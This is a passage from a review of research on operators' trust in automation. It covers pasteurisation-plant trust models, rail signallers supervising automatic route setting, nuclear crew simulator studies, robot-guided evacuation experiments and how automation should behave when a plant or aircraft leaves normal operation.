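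Suppose performance has been steady at 80 per cent with no faults. Ignoring random variation, trust settles at 9.1. A size-3 fault then occurs and performance drops to 70:

T = 0.570 × 9.11 − 0.740 × 3 + 0.062 × 70 − 0.013 × 80 = 6.3

The table continues the example, with performance returning to 80 if the fault disappears after a single trial and remaining at 70 if the fault stays.

| Trial | Trust if the fault disappears | Trust if the fault stays |
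|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 (fault occurs) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

Most of the lost trust returns after one good trial, and the rest takes several more. This fits the first experiment in John Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, in which the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

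The right-hand column fits the experiment less well. In Jieun Lee's account of the 1992 results, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and then partly recovered, even while the fault continued. In the equation, trust keeps falling towards a new level during a constant fault, and it can recover only if performance improves, for example because operators learn to keep up production despite the fault.

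The fault scale is also crude, because it treats the step from no fault to a 15 per cent fault the same as the step from 15 to 20 per cent. Other work on the pasteurisation plant found that even small errors could greatly reduce trust, and that operators became less sensitive as errors grew. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation adds these influences together without explaining why, and that it may apply only to this one experiment because it requires measured faults and performance.

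The equation's short memory is a bigger limitation for a control room. Moray told Raeth and Reising that going back two or three trials had not improved the fit. After about ten good trials, the predicted trust is almost the same as after ten thousand, and one fault lowers it by the same amount in either case. This may describe people in their first three days at a plant, but nobody fitted the equation to operators with ten years of experience. Raeth and Reising gave their simulated experienced pilots a longer memory, which softened the effect of each failure, but they based this on theory, not on measurements of pilots' trust.

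### Trust against self-confidence

Whether operators use automation depends on their confidence in their own manual skill as well as their trust in the automation. In further experiments for the dissertation, John Lee asked participants to rate both their trust in the plant's three automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. They tended to choose automation when trust exceeded self-confidence, and manual control when self-confidence was higher.

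In the worked example, an operator with a self-confidence of 7 would take over after the fault, when trust falls to 6.3, and hand control back one trial later, when trust returns to 8.5. An operator with a self-confidence of 5 would keep using the automation through the single fault and, if the fault persisted, would take over only after the sixth faulty trial, when trust fell just below 5.

John Lee's model of how people choose between manual and automatic control combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards one or the other. It accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in use of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results and showed that the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. These biases can be strong. In Jieun Lee's replication, three of the nine students ran the pump only by hand and three only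 automatically.

Reliance may also return more slowly than trust. Victor Riley, whose experiments Raeth and Reising drew on, observed that when automation mainly saves effort, people turn it off quickly after a failure but are slower to turn it back on once it recovers.

Trust and self-confidence change for different reasons. According to the EUROCONTROL review, properties of the system, such as real or apparent false diagnoses, lower trust, while the operator's own experience of accidents lowers self-confidence. An operator can therefore come to rely more on automation without trusting it more. If manual skill fades through lack of practice, as Bainbridge argued, an operator who notices will lose self-confidence and rely more on the automation. Participants in the pasteurisation studies sometimes used automation they knew was unreliable because they could not manage the plant by hand. A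 log of how often a crew uses a controller is therefore not enough to tell whether they trust it or lack confidence in their own manual control.

### What trust rests on

The equation treats trust as a response to what the automation has just done. Lee and See included this in a wider account with three bases for trust:

- Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it.
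- Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

An operator who knows that an automatic system has set the last 200 valve line-ups correctly has knowledge of its performance. Knowing that the system confirms each move by reading a position sensor is knowledge of its process. Knowing that its designers meant it for plant start-up, and never considered isolating a leaking pipe, is knowledge of its purpose. An operator who knew only about the 200 successes would have no warning that a jammed sensor or a leaking pipe could cause problems, but one who also knew the system's process or purpose might.

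People can infer one basis for trust from another, as when an operator watches a controller for months and works out its rules. Lee and See argue that trust is more fragile when it has only one basis than when it has several. Trust can also begin before any direct experience of a machine, through its reputation or what colleagues say about it. Lee and See cite Zuboff's 1988 study of workplaces adopting new technology, in which trust came first from trial and error, then from understanding how the technology worked, and only later from faith. This is close to the order Muir had originally expected.

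### Three tests of good trust

Lee and See add two tests to calibration, because an operator's trust can match the automation's average capability and still be wrong for particular conditions. Suppose an automatic system makes the right decision 99 times in 100 in normal traffic but only 60 times in 100 during disruption. If 95 per cent of its decisions come in normal traffic, it is right about 97 per cent of the time overall. An operator who always expects 97 per cent accuracy is well calibrated on average but trusts the system far too much during disruption.

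Resolution is how sharply trust changes when capability changes. If the operator expected 99 per cent in normal traffic and 95 per cent during disruption, trust would fall, as it should, but by only four points when capability fell by 39.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and moment. With high functional specificity, an operator can trust a system to route trains that are on time but distrust its choices for late ones. When functional specificity is low, distrust of one function can spread to another, as it did from a pump's display to its sound control. Trust with high temporal specificity changes as soon as conditions do, while trust with low temporal specificity follows only the long-run record.

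These tests also explain why a trusting person is not necessarily careless. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at noticing when automation is and is not capable, though they present this as an idea to test.

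### Signallers and automatic route setting

Students in a three-day experiment have little time to develop this kind of selective trust. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied signallers who had used Automatic Route Setting (ARS) for years. ARS uses the timetable to set routes for trains on parts of the British railway, and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers supervise it and can set a route before ARS does, block it from a section of track or switch it off. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to judge from experience when to step in.

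Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, always from 4:30 to 6 p.m., and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
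| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating about signalling | 8% | 0–21% |

Signallers handling almost the same trains at the same workstation behaved very differently. Balfe and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between individuals. But one signaller, observed at the same workstation on two days that ran smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a stable personal level of trust cannot fully explain the variation.

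The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. Their overall trust was neutral. They all agreed that ARS performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it performed well in disturbed conditions, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Their trust was fairly specific, yet only one chose not to use ARS during an observation.

The researchers compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened less reported more overall trust in ARS, rated it as more predictable and reliable, and reported a better understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to find ARS easy to understand. How much signallers monitored was not related to any of the ratings.

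Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. This does not show that competence is unimportant. When every signaller agrees that ARS works well in normal running, that shared opinion cannot explain why some intervene more than others. Competence may make a system acceptable in the first place, while understanding affects how closely people supervise it.

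The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers compared 19 statements across three activities and found nine significant results in 57 tests, where about three would be expected by chance. They also did not check whether signallers who said they understood ARS actually did. Signallers who intervened less gave higher ratings to the statement that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although ARS does not show the route it is about to set. Some answers may therefore reflect a generally favourable view of ARS, and people who leave a system alone may just assume that they understand it.

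The EUROCONTROL review reports that air traffic controllers had also come to rely on short-term conflict alerts, which warn of aircraft getting too close, despite known problems with the alerts' reliability. Its explanation is that controllers will trust a tool if they understand its limits and can see its benefits.

### What routine experience leaves out

Operators can learn an automated system's limits first-hand only if they see it in situations it handles badly. Rail signallers deal with late trains and failed equipment often enough to learn that Automatic Route Setting (ARS) works poorly during disruption. Reactor crews rarely see their automation reach its limits outside the simulator.

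Trust also affects how much evidence an operator collects. As trust rises, people monitor less, so they see fewer of the times when the automation nearly failed. Moray argued that this is not necessarily complacency, since it is rational to check a highly reliable system less often. But even sensible checking will miss some faults, and an operator may count a missed fault as another success. Distrust cuts off evidence more completely, because someone who always runs the pump by hand never finds out whether its automatic controller has improved.

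Operators mostly see automation succeed at small, routine corrections. Suppose a crew has watched an automatic water-level controller make 10,000 small corrections and respond to five large disturbances, all without an error. If the events are independent, the crew can be 95 per cent confident that the controller fails in no more than about 3 in 10,000 small corrections. For large disturbances, the crew can be equally confident only that the failure rate is no more than about 45 per cent. However, the crew may remember all 10,005 successes as a single record.

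## Does trust built in routine work carry over to an emergency?

The crew with those 10,005 remembered successes might face a leaking steam pipe. The pressure in the steam generator drops, the water boils harder, and the bubbles push the water level up even though the plant is losing water. A simple controller that responds only to the level will cut the feedwater, which makes matters worse. A better controller also compares the steam leaving with the water entering, so it keeps supplying water. An operator who sees a high and rising level may conclude that the better controller has failed.

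Trust could carry over into this leak as an attitude, with the crew still believing that the controller will work properly, or as reliance, with the crew leaving it in automatic. As in routine work, one can persist without the other. A crew that trusts the controller may still switch to manual because the emergency procedure requires it.

Whether the trust or the reliance is still warranted is a separate question that depends on the controller and the leak. To judge it, a researcher has to know what the controller would have done if the crew had not intervened.

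Operators can make the mistake of relying on the simple controller in conditions it can't handle, or of abandoning the better one while it still works, much as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling. A general rule to trust automation less in emergencies would prevent the first mistake and encourage the second.

### What a routine record is worth in an emergency

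Suppose an automatic system has handled 999 of 1,000 routine cases correctly, and two of three emergencies. Its overall success rate is 99.8 per cent, but its success rate in emergencies is 67 per cent. With only three emergencies to go on, the true rate in emergencies could be anywhere between about 9 and 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The pooled figure mostly reflects how long the plant has gone without an emergency. If the system handles another 9,000 routine cases correctly, the figure rises to 99.98 per cent, although those cases add no evidence about how the system performs in emergencies.

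Ignoring the routine record would also be a mistake, since the same sensors, pumps and software may be at work in both situations. One compromise is to count each routine case as a fraction, w, of an emergency case:

estimated success rate in an emergency = (2 + 999w) / (3 + 1,000w)

| Weight of a routine case (w) | Estimated success rate in an emergency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.001 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 92% |
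| 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 99.8% |

An operator who counts 100 routine cases as equal to one emergency still arrives at 92 per cent. After years of quiet running, a crew's routine experience outweighs what it has seen in emergencies, even if each routine case counts for little.

The argument over whether trust should carry over is therefore largely about the weight w. It should be high if the automation does the same job in an emergency, from the same measurements and within the range its designers tested, and close to zero if the emergency takes the automation outside that range. Operators often can't tell which is the case, because they see the same controller on the same panel. In the steam leak, the simple controller runs its usual software on its usual sensor, and only the meaning of the reading has changed.

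Distrust can spread for equally poor reasons. In the pasteurisation experiments, a bad display made people distrust a pump control that worked well. If the same happens in an emergency, one misleading alarm could make a crew distrust a controller beside it that works well.

### Evidence from nuclear crews

The most direct evidence comes from the Halden Reactor Project. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews* describes an analysis of simulator data on operators' trust and on how accurately they judged their own performance. Accuracy matters because a crew that wrongly thinks it is doing well sees no reason to change its approach or ask for help.

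The analysis covered rule-based scenarios, where the crew can recognise the situation and apply a known rule or procedure, and knowledge-based scenarios, where no ready rule fits, so the crew has to reason from its understanding of the plant. Halden researchers drew the same distinction in *Crew Situation Awareness, Diagnoses, and Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Process*, a study in which eight crews worked through five scenarios over two or three days.

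In the knowledge-based scenarios, operators' trust in the automation was highly correlated with how they rated their own performance. Operators with high trust overestimated how well they were doing, those with low trust underestimated it, and those with moderate trust judged it realistically. The researchers found no such correlation in the rule-based scenarios.

They interpreted this as a sign that trust affects how operators judge their own performance. The influence could also run the other way, if operators who felt they were doing well gave the automation some of the credit. A general habit of giving high ratings is a less likely explanation, because it should have produced a correlation in the rule-based scenarios too. Procedures may account for the difference between the scenarios. A crew following a procedure can check its progress by whether each step has the expected result. Without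 that check, operators may judge their own performance by how well the automation seems to be working.

If self-assessment rises steadily with trust, from too low to too high, it must be about right somewhere in between. The level of trust at which this happens probably depends on how well the automation handles the scenario, so the realistic judgements at intermediate trust are not a reason to aim for moderate trust everywhere.

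The distinction between rule-based and knowledge-based scenarios also doesn't match the one between routine work and emergencies. A scram with a matching procedure is rule-based, however serious it is, while a small fault that nobody has seen before can be knowledge-based. The Halden result suggests that misplaced trust does more harm in unfamiliar events than in dangerous ones that the crew has practised. It doesn't show whether the operators' trust came from routine work or formed during the scenario.

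To find out whether trust carries over, researchers would have to measure the same operators' trust in normal running and again in an emergency. Very few studies have done so, and recent work has not changed that. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had people carry out a simulated nuclear emergency procedure on a computerised procedure system at two levels of automation. That design compares the two levels within an emergency, so it can't show what changed when the emergency began. Halden ran a simulator experiment called "Trust in Automation" in 1997. Jamieson and Skraaning list it among the project's automation studies, but it was not one of the four they reanalysed.

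Most of the other evidence is indirect. It comes from people who were not plant operators, or from situations that were not plant emergencies.

### The first failure after a run of successes

Trust carried over from routine work can do harm when the automation itself fails. The first failure tends to be the hardest to catch, because nothing in the operator's experience suggests it could happen. Researchers call this the first-failure effect.

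Much of the explanation concerns attention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviewed earlier experiments in which people monitored highly reliable automation less well than unreliable automation. In one of these, people caught more failures with less reliable automation, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In another experiment, reliability affected monitoring when people had several tasks but not when monitoring was their only one, so the pattern may depend on having other things to do. Two teams put the automated task in the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid looking at it, and monitoring did not recover. An emergency gives operators many competing tasks at once, so it is a bad time to rely on them to closely monitor a machine that has never failed.

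People can also learn about a weakness without experiencing it. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), participants handled simulated air traffic either by hand or with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The researchers told some participants to expect constant reliability and others to expect it to vary. The automation missed one conflict, at a point when expected reliability was either high or low.

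Participants' trust in the automation rose with time on the task before the failure. But they trusted it less when they expected low reliability, and they were better at detecting the failure if it happened then. They had not yet seen the automation fail, so the difference came from what the researchers had told them about its reliability. This is encouraging for control rooms, where a crew may never see its automation reach its limits. However, the failure occurred in an ordinary traffic task, and a warning from a training course months earlier may have less effect on a crew in the middle of an emergency.

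Bowden and colleagues also found that automation reduced participants' workload and made them feel less engaged, but did not improve their performance on the tasks that were not automated. This fits poorly with the idea that people neglect reliable automation because they are putting their attention to better use on other tasks.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), another air traffic study, suggests that providing a lower-degree aid alongside a higher-degree one could help when only the higher-degree aid fails, but could do harm when both fail. Two aids may seldom fail together in routine work, but in an emergency one broken sensor or lost power supply can affect both. Expected reliability can therefore mislead here too, because a crew that has learned to check one aid against the other may lose that check when it needs it.

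First failures are also hard to study because each person can experience only one. After that, they know the automation can fail. Each participant therefore provides only one data point, which is whether they caught the failure. If half of 50 participants catch it, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With eight crews, it is about 35 points, so measuring the effect precisely would take many more licensed crews, which are scarce.

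### Does risk raise trust?

An emergency brings more work and worse consequences, and each might affect trust differently. In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two effects. They tested 40 undergraduates and analysed data from 38. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while watching four engine gauges with the help of an alarm. In each 20-minute block, the alarm correctly signalled 14 faults and gave six false alarms, so it was right only 70 per cent of the time.

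Every student did an easy and a hard version of the joystick task. The researchers told half of the students that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, but never enforced this. Students who heard this warning rated the risk at 44 out of 60, compared with 30 for the others.

| Group | Trust in the alarm's performance, easy task | Trust in the alarm's performance, hard task |
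|---|---|---|
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |

Trust appears to rise with difficulty under threat and to fall with difficulty when there is no threat. The researchers assessed this with Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. The factor was 4.6 for the effect of difficulty depending on threat, which is moderate support. Taken separately, the rise under threat had a factor of only 1.9, and the fall without threat had a factor of 0.75, which slightly favours no change.

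The paper's title therefore overstates the result. "High workload" is also a doubtful description, because the students rated the workload of the easy and hard versions almost the same, at 49.8 and 51.7 on a scale that runs to 126. Two of the same researchers had earlier found lower trust when the joystick task was harder, but this experiment did not reproduce that finding. The threat of having to repeat a dull experiment is also much less serious than that of losing control of a reactor.

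The alarm was equally reliable in every condition, so a change in the alarm can't explain the shift in trust. Sato and colleagues also found no matching measurable differences in the students' attention or performance, so trust apparently changed without a change in behaviour. If operators respond similarly, a crew's stated trust during an emergency may reflect how threatening the situation feels, and an experimenter who measured only trust could wrongly conclude that the crew had changed how it used the automation.

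### Following a robot through smoke

Researchers have had to look outside control rooms for an experiment with a more convincing threat. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a building fire. The 42 volunteers were mostly of college age, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The researchers told them to follow a robot to a conference room, where they would read an article and take a comprehension test.

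*In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes an experiment in which a robot guided some volunteers well. For others, a hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room or in circles. The team then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. Outside the conference room, the robot pointed the volunteers away from the marked exit.

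In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half had watched it guide badly minutes before. In some later versions, an experimenter had told the volunteers that the robot was broken. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two stayed with it to wait for instructions and three left by the marked exit.

The volunteers relied on the robot when they followed it, but they may have doubted it, and some noticed that it was going the wrong way. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people trust machines too much in an emergency, though commentators often cite it as proof. Following the robot was not clearly foolish either, since a guide robot in a burning building might have information about the fire that a fixed exit sign lacks. It was more clearly a mistake in versions where the robot made obvious errors during the emergency.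 According to The Christian Science Monitor, only errors of that kind made the volunteers question its directions.

The robot's poor routine record did not carry over into the emergency at all for the 13 people who had seen it guide badly. All of them relied on it, despite having good reason to distrust it. This is almost the reverse of a crew becoming overconfident after a long good record. The emergency seems to have cancelled the effect of what people had learned just before it, and the robot's behaviour at that moment mattered much more.

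Too many people followed the robot for luck to explain it. If 13 out of 13 people follow, one can be 95 per cent confident that at least 79 per cent of similar people would do so in the same situation. It is less certain how far the result applies to other situations. *The Development of Overtrust* points out that in earlier virtual experiments by the same research group, where nobody could be harmed, people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. It suggests that danger may increase overtrust, possibly because people in danger are more willing to hand over responsibility.

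*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later virtual experiment and gives figures for several conditions. A robot led remote participants to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, and then offered to help them escape. In some conditions, a crowd ran the other way. The robot either led the person to the exit or pointed them towards another robot further along.

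| What the person had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed directions from one robot to the next |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

Here, the robot's routine record did carry over to the emergency. When a robot that led people had made an earlier mistake, the share who followed it fell by 15 percentage points if there was no crowd, and by more than 30 if a crowd was running the other way. People seem to have overlooked the mistake more readily when, like the volunteers in the smoke, they had no other guidance. How the robot guided people mattered even more than its record. Without a crowd or a mistake, 75 per cent followed a robot that went with them, compared with 27 per cent when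 the robot only gave directions.

People's recorded movements in these experiments often conflicted with what they later said they had done. Some people also set off towards the robot's exit and then changed their minds, which a single count of followers doesn't capture.

Wagner reports that the group's attempts to confirm its virtual results with physical robots had mixed success, so the unanimous result from 2016 is best treated as one striking experiment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual building designed to get closer to real danger without the expense and risk of a staged fire. A robot gives a tour, makes two obvious navigation errors, and then offers guidance when a fire or a gunman appears. Before the emergency, the robot explains that people may leave by any exit. This makes them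 less likely to follow it just because they think the experiment requires them to.

In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues added a comparison group to the gunman scenario. In this group, the robot announces an emergency and shuts itself down. Some people might hide or run the wrong way without any advice, and an experiment without this group would count their behaviour as overtrust. They report that participants took the virtual crisis seriously and acted much as people had in the physical studies. They give no percentages, so their account doesn't show how often the 2016 result recurs.

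In a simulated evacuation reported in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd when it explained its directions. Designers might hope that explanations help people decide when to follow, but following more often is an improvement only if the robot is right.

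Operators should be better protected than these evacuees, who had known the robot for only a few minutes and had little else to go on. Operators have procedures, colleagues, years of experience with the automation, and instruments to check it against. Their situation is most like the evacuees' when no procedure covers the event and they can no longer trust their instruments.

### Pilots who took over from automation they trusted

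Test pilots have done the opposite of the people in the smoke, who relied on a machine they had reason to distrust. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on a small aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. In many of the tests, a safety pilot on board could take back control with a switch.

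The researchers distinguish a person's trust from a trust threshold, the level of trust that person needs to let the automation continue. The person intervenes when the threshold rises above their trust. In the pasteurisation experiments, operators similarly took over when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, but in the flight tests the threshold also depended on how risky and difficult the situation was at that moment.

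A pilot takes over from the automation when trust is below a threshold, and that threshold can change between phases of flight even if trust does not. To use invented numbers, if trust stays at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.3 during taxiing, 0.5 in cruise and 0.8 on landing, the pilot will take over only for the landing. In the similar pattern that Wang and colleagues describe, the threshold was very low during taxiing, rose through take-off, settled in flight and was highest on landing. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch. In cruise, trust itself grew slowly as the automation held the flight path more precisely than the pilot could.

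The pilots could also be too reluctant to rely on the automation. Some tests required deliberately rocking the aircraft to measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the automation was, even though they knew it had finer control. The automation's good record in smooth flight did not lead them to trust it in an uncomfortable manoeuvre, although it probably should have.

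This evidence is thin. It comes from three engineers and two pilots, who rated their past trust while reviewing videos and flight data. They based the ratings partly on when the pilot had taken over, so the ratings can't independently explain the takeovers. The flights Wang and colleagues analysed were normal, so a high threshold on landing is only weak evidence about emergencies.

Still, the threshold suggests why danger might increase reliance in one setting and reduce it in another. A test pilot can fly the aircraft without the automation, while the evacuees had no comparable skill. If this difference is the reason, a crew whose manual skill has faded is more like the evacuees than the pilot. Nobody has tested this with control-room crews.

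Trust may also help in a tense moment. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 drivers between March and July 2024 about Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that steers and brakes but requires constant supervision. All had used it for at least six months, and 15 used it for 90 per cent or more of their driving. Some let their attention wander because they trusted the system. One driver fell asleep for a few seconds on a motorway, and another described zoning out on long journeys. But the researchers concluded that, in other situations, similar trust helped drivers stay calm, avoid overreacting and take over smoothly when something unexpected happened.

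This possible benefit matters because a frightened operator who seizes every control at once can make a manageable fault worse. The interviews can't establish the benefit, though, because the drivers were mostly enthusiasts describing their own behaviour, and nobody measured how well they took over. One driver also recalled that taking over stopped being frightening after a few times, because by then the driver knew what to expect. For that driver, practice at taking over may have reduced fear more than trust in the system did.

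Several drivers had also learned to trust the system only in particular conditions. They used it on motorways and avoided it in busy city streets, much as the rail signallers distinguished between normal running and disruption. One driver had to relearn what the car could and couldn't do after each software update. A control-room crew faces the same problem if an update changes how its automation responds to a rare event. Routine work may feel the same for months after the update, and the crew will go into its next emergency relying partly on experience with the old version.

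## What should automation do when a plant leaves normal operation?

A crew's routine experience with a controller is useful in an emergency only if the controller is still running and still doing the same job. Designers largely decide in advance whether it will be. When a pump fails or the reactor shuts down, the automation can hand its tasks back to the crew, carry on at its present level, take on more, or keep the same division of tasks and change only what the screens show. Each option rests on assumptions about how ready the crew is and how well the automation can handle the situation.

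| Option | Assumption about the crew | Assumption about the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control back | They know the state of the plant well enough to take over at once, and have time for the extra work. | It can't be relied on outside the conditions it was built for. |
| Hold the present level | They remember what it is doing and will notice if it goes wrong. | Its measurements and rules still fit the plant. |
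| Take on more | They are too busy or too slow to do the task, but can check the result. | It can recognise the situation and respond correctly. |
| Change only the display | They can do the work if they have the right information in front of them. | It can recognise the situation well enough to choose that information. |

Most plants use several of these options at once. When a French reactor leaves its protected range, a protection system detects this and takes corrective action by itself for at least thirty minutes, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work. The operators use that time to diagnose the plant's condition, and only then take the manual actions that bring it to a safe state. Protection systems therefore do more just when other automation may be shutting off. Few people dispute this arrangement, since it spares the crew from acting on a first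 guess. The harder choice is what to do with the automation that crews use every day, such as start-up sequences, ordinary controllers and procedure software.

### Handing control back

At a scram or a turbine trip (an automatic shutdown of the turbine), General Electric's Power Generation Control System hands its work back to the crew. O'Hara and Higgins explain that the system manages normal operations and can't change a safety-related system, even in automatic mode. It prompts the operator to make any such change by hand. At a scram, the crew therefore loses help mainly with work that the scram has interrupted anyway, while separate protection systems shut down the reactor. Handing the work back probably does little harm in this case, and the rule is simple enough for every operator to remember. CODA, the air traffic assistant, avoids the handover by leaving emergencies to the controller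 from the start.

The disadvantage is greater when someone still has to finish the automation's work. *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) describes such a case from Sweden, based on observing turbine operators in a full-scope simulator and interviewing seven of them. The seven worked at the Oskarshamn 3 reactor, according to *Levels of Automation and User Control* (2008), Andersson's earlier report on the same study. Their automatic turbine system takes the turbine from standstill to supplying the grid through a series of stable states numbered 0 to 7. In automatic mode, it runs its sequences without a break. In step mode, it completes one sequence and waits for the operator to start the next. In manual mode, the operator works the pumps and valves from the wall panels, one at a time or in groups.

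The operators preferred step mode because the automatic sequences ran too fast to follow. But if something failed during a start-up, they had to switch straight from step mode to manual and stay there until they found the fault. The system's panel did not show what was happening in the process, so they had to piece this together from wall panels, computers, paper charts of the sequences and logic diagrams. The more automation they had been using, the harder they found it to trace faults.

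Small flaws in the display caused some of the difficulty. If a condition failed and then recovered, a light on the panel blinked, but the control room's event list, where operators would normally look next, did not record it. One operator tripped the turbine by starting a sequence without first pressing the button that would have shown an unmet condition.

Interviews with seven people can't show how much longer recovery took, but operators elsewhere in the region have made similar complaints. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) summarises work by Hurlen and colleagues with 19 participants in five control rooms in two countries. A typical turbine system in these control rooms had about six sequences, 15 to 20 main steps and 50 to 70 sub-steps. After an interruption, operators struggled to understand what they needed to do.

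The automation also surprised operators when control passed from manual to automatic. An operator who has dealt with a fault by hand may have left open a valve that must be shut for the automatic sequence. A system that returns control to the crew during a disturbance therefore creates two transitions, and the second comes when the crew believes the disturbance is over.

The Swedish system also has a gentler fallback. When a fault sets back the turbine process, the system lets it settle at the highest stable state it can still maintain, so the operator starts from a known condition instead of the middle of a sequence. The operators did not welcome these fallbacks because each one delayed the plant's return to the grid, but a state that is easy to understand may be worth the lost production.

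Better displays could make it easier for operators to take over when automation hands back control. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, describes turbine automation for the Swedish reactor Ringhals 2 that shows whether each sequence is in manual or automatic control and whether its entry conditions are satisfied. The Oskarshamn operators had to search for much of this information. However, a description of the design is not evidence that operators recover faster with it.

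### A handover with no time to spare

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how badly a handover can go when the task can't wait. According to the French investigators' final report, ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes while it was cruising over the Atlantic at night. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The captain was on a rest break. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and stalled within about a minute. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

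It was reasonable for the autopilot to disconnect, since it could not work properly with false airspeeds. But the readings were wrong for only about a minute, and an aircraft in steady cruise can usually fly that long on roughly its existing pitch and engine power. A mode between full automation and none, which simply held both, might have been enough until the readings recovered.

Handing control back to people is safer in a reactor control room than in a cockpit. A reactor crew has more people, written procedures for most disturbances, and a protection system that can shut the reactor down without them. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a shutdown. Reactor operators also usually have minutes to respond, while the pilots had only seconds. The accident is most relevant to tasks that need continuous control, such as keeping the water level in a steam generator within limits just after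 a feedwater pump fails. An operator who has to take over that task without warning faces some of the same difficulty as the pilots, because the level keeps moving while they work out what has happened.

### Holding the present level

The level of automation often stays the same by default, because an ordinary controller keeps running through a disturbance unless a designer has written a rule that stops it. The crew then does not have to take over its work during their busiest minutes and can deal with the fault.

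People who can choose may keep automation for the work that a fault has not affected. In an experiment by Shaw and colleagues (2010), which O'Hara and Higgins review, students controlled three unmanned aircraft and sometimes met an event that the automation could not handle. They took manual control of the affected parts of the work and increased the automation of the rest. The experiment did not show that this approach helps, although it seems sensible for a control room too. The students did not handle the unexpected events significantly faster when they had more levels of automation to choose from.

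Automation that keeps running during a plant fault can also make the fault worse. Slides on experiments at Halden from SINTEF (2024), a Norwegian research organisation, outline how this might happen in a nuclear plant. Automatic systems keep working toward their set goals without information about failures elsewhere in the process, and they do not detect when they have passed their design limits. Their corrections hide the failures from the crew, as Bainbridge warned, and two systems may work against each other.

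When such a system reaches its limit, the crew gets the task back in worse condition. Andersson calls the sudden collapse in performance that follows "brittle failure." Manual performance tends to decline gradually, which gives people a chance to notice. Suppose a controller opens a feedwater valve a little further every minute to make up for a leak. The operator can still increase the flow if the controller hands over when the valve is half open, but not if it waits until the valve is fully open.

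Andersson also recalls the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, which grounded near Nantucket Island in the United States. Its navigation system lost the GPS signal and switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The crew did not notice for several hours. The automation failed during ordinary sailing, and the analysts Lützhöft and Dekker also found causes in the crew's teamwork and the organisation. The case is still a useful comparison with Air France 447, where the automation also lost a measurement it depended on. The aircraft's automation stopped abruptly and left the pilots with too much to do, while the ship's continued so quietly that the crew saw no reason to act.

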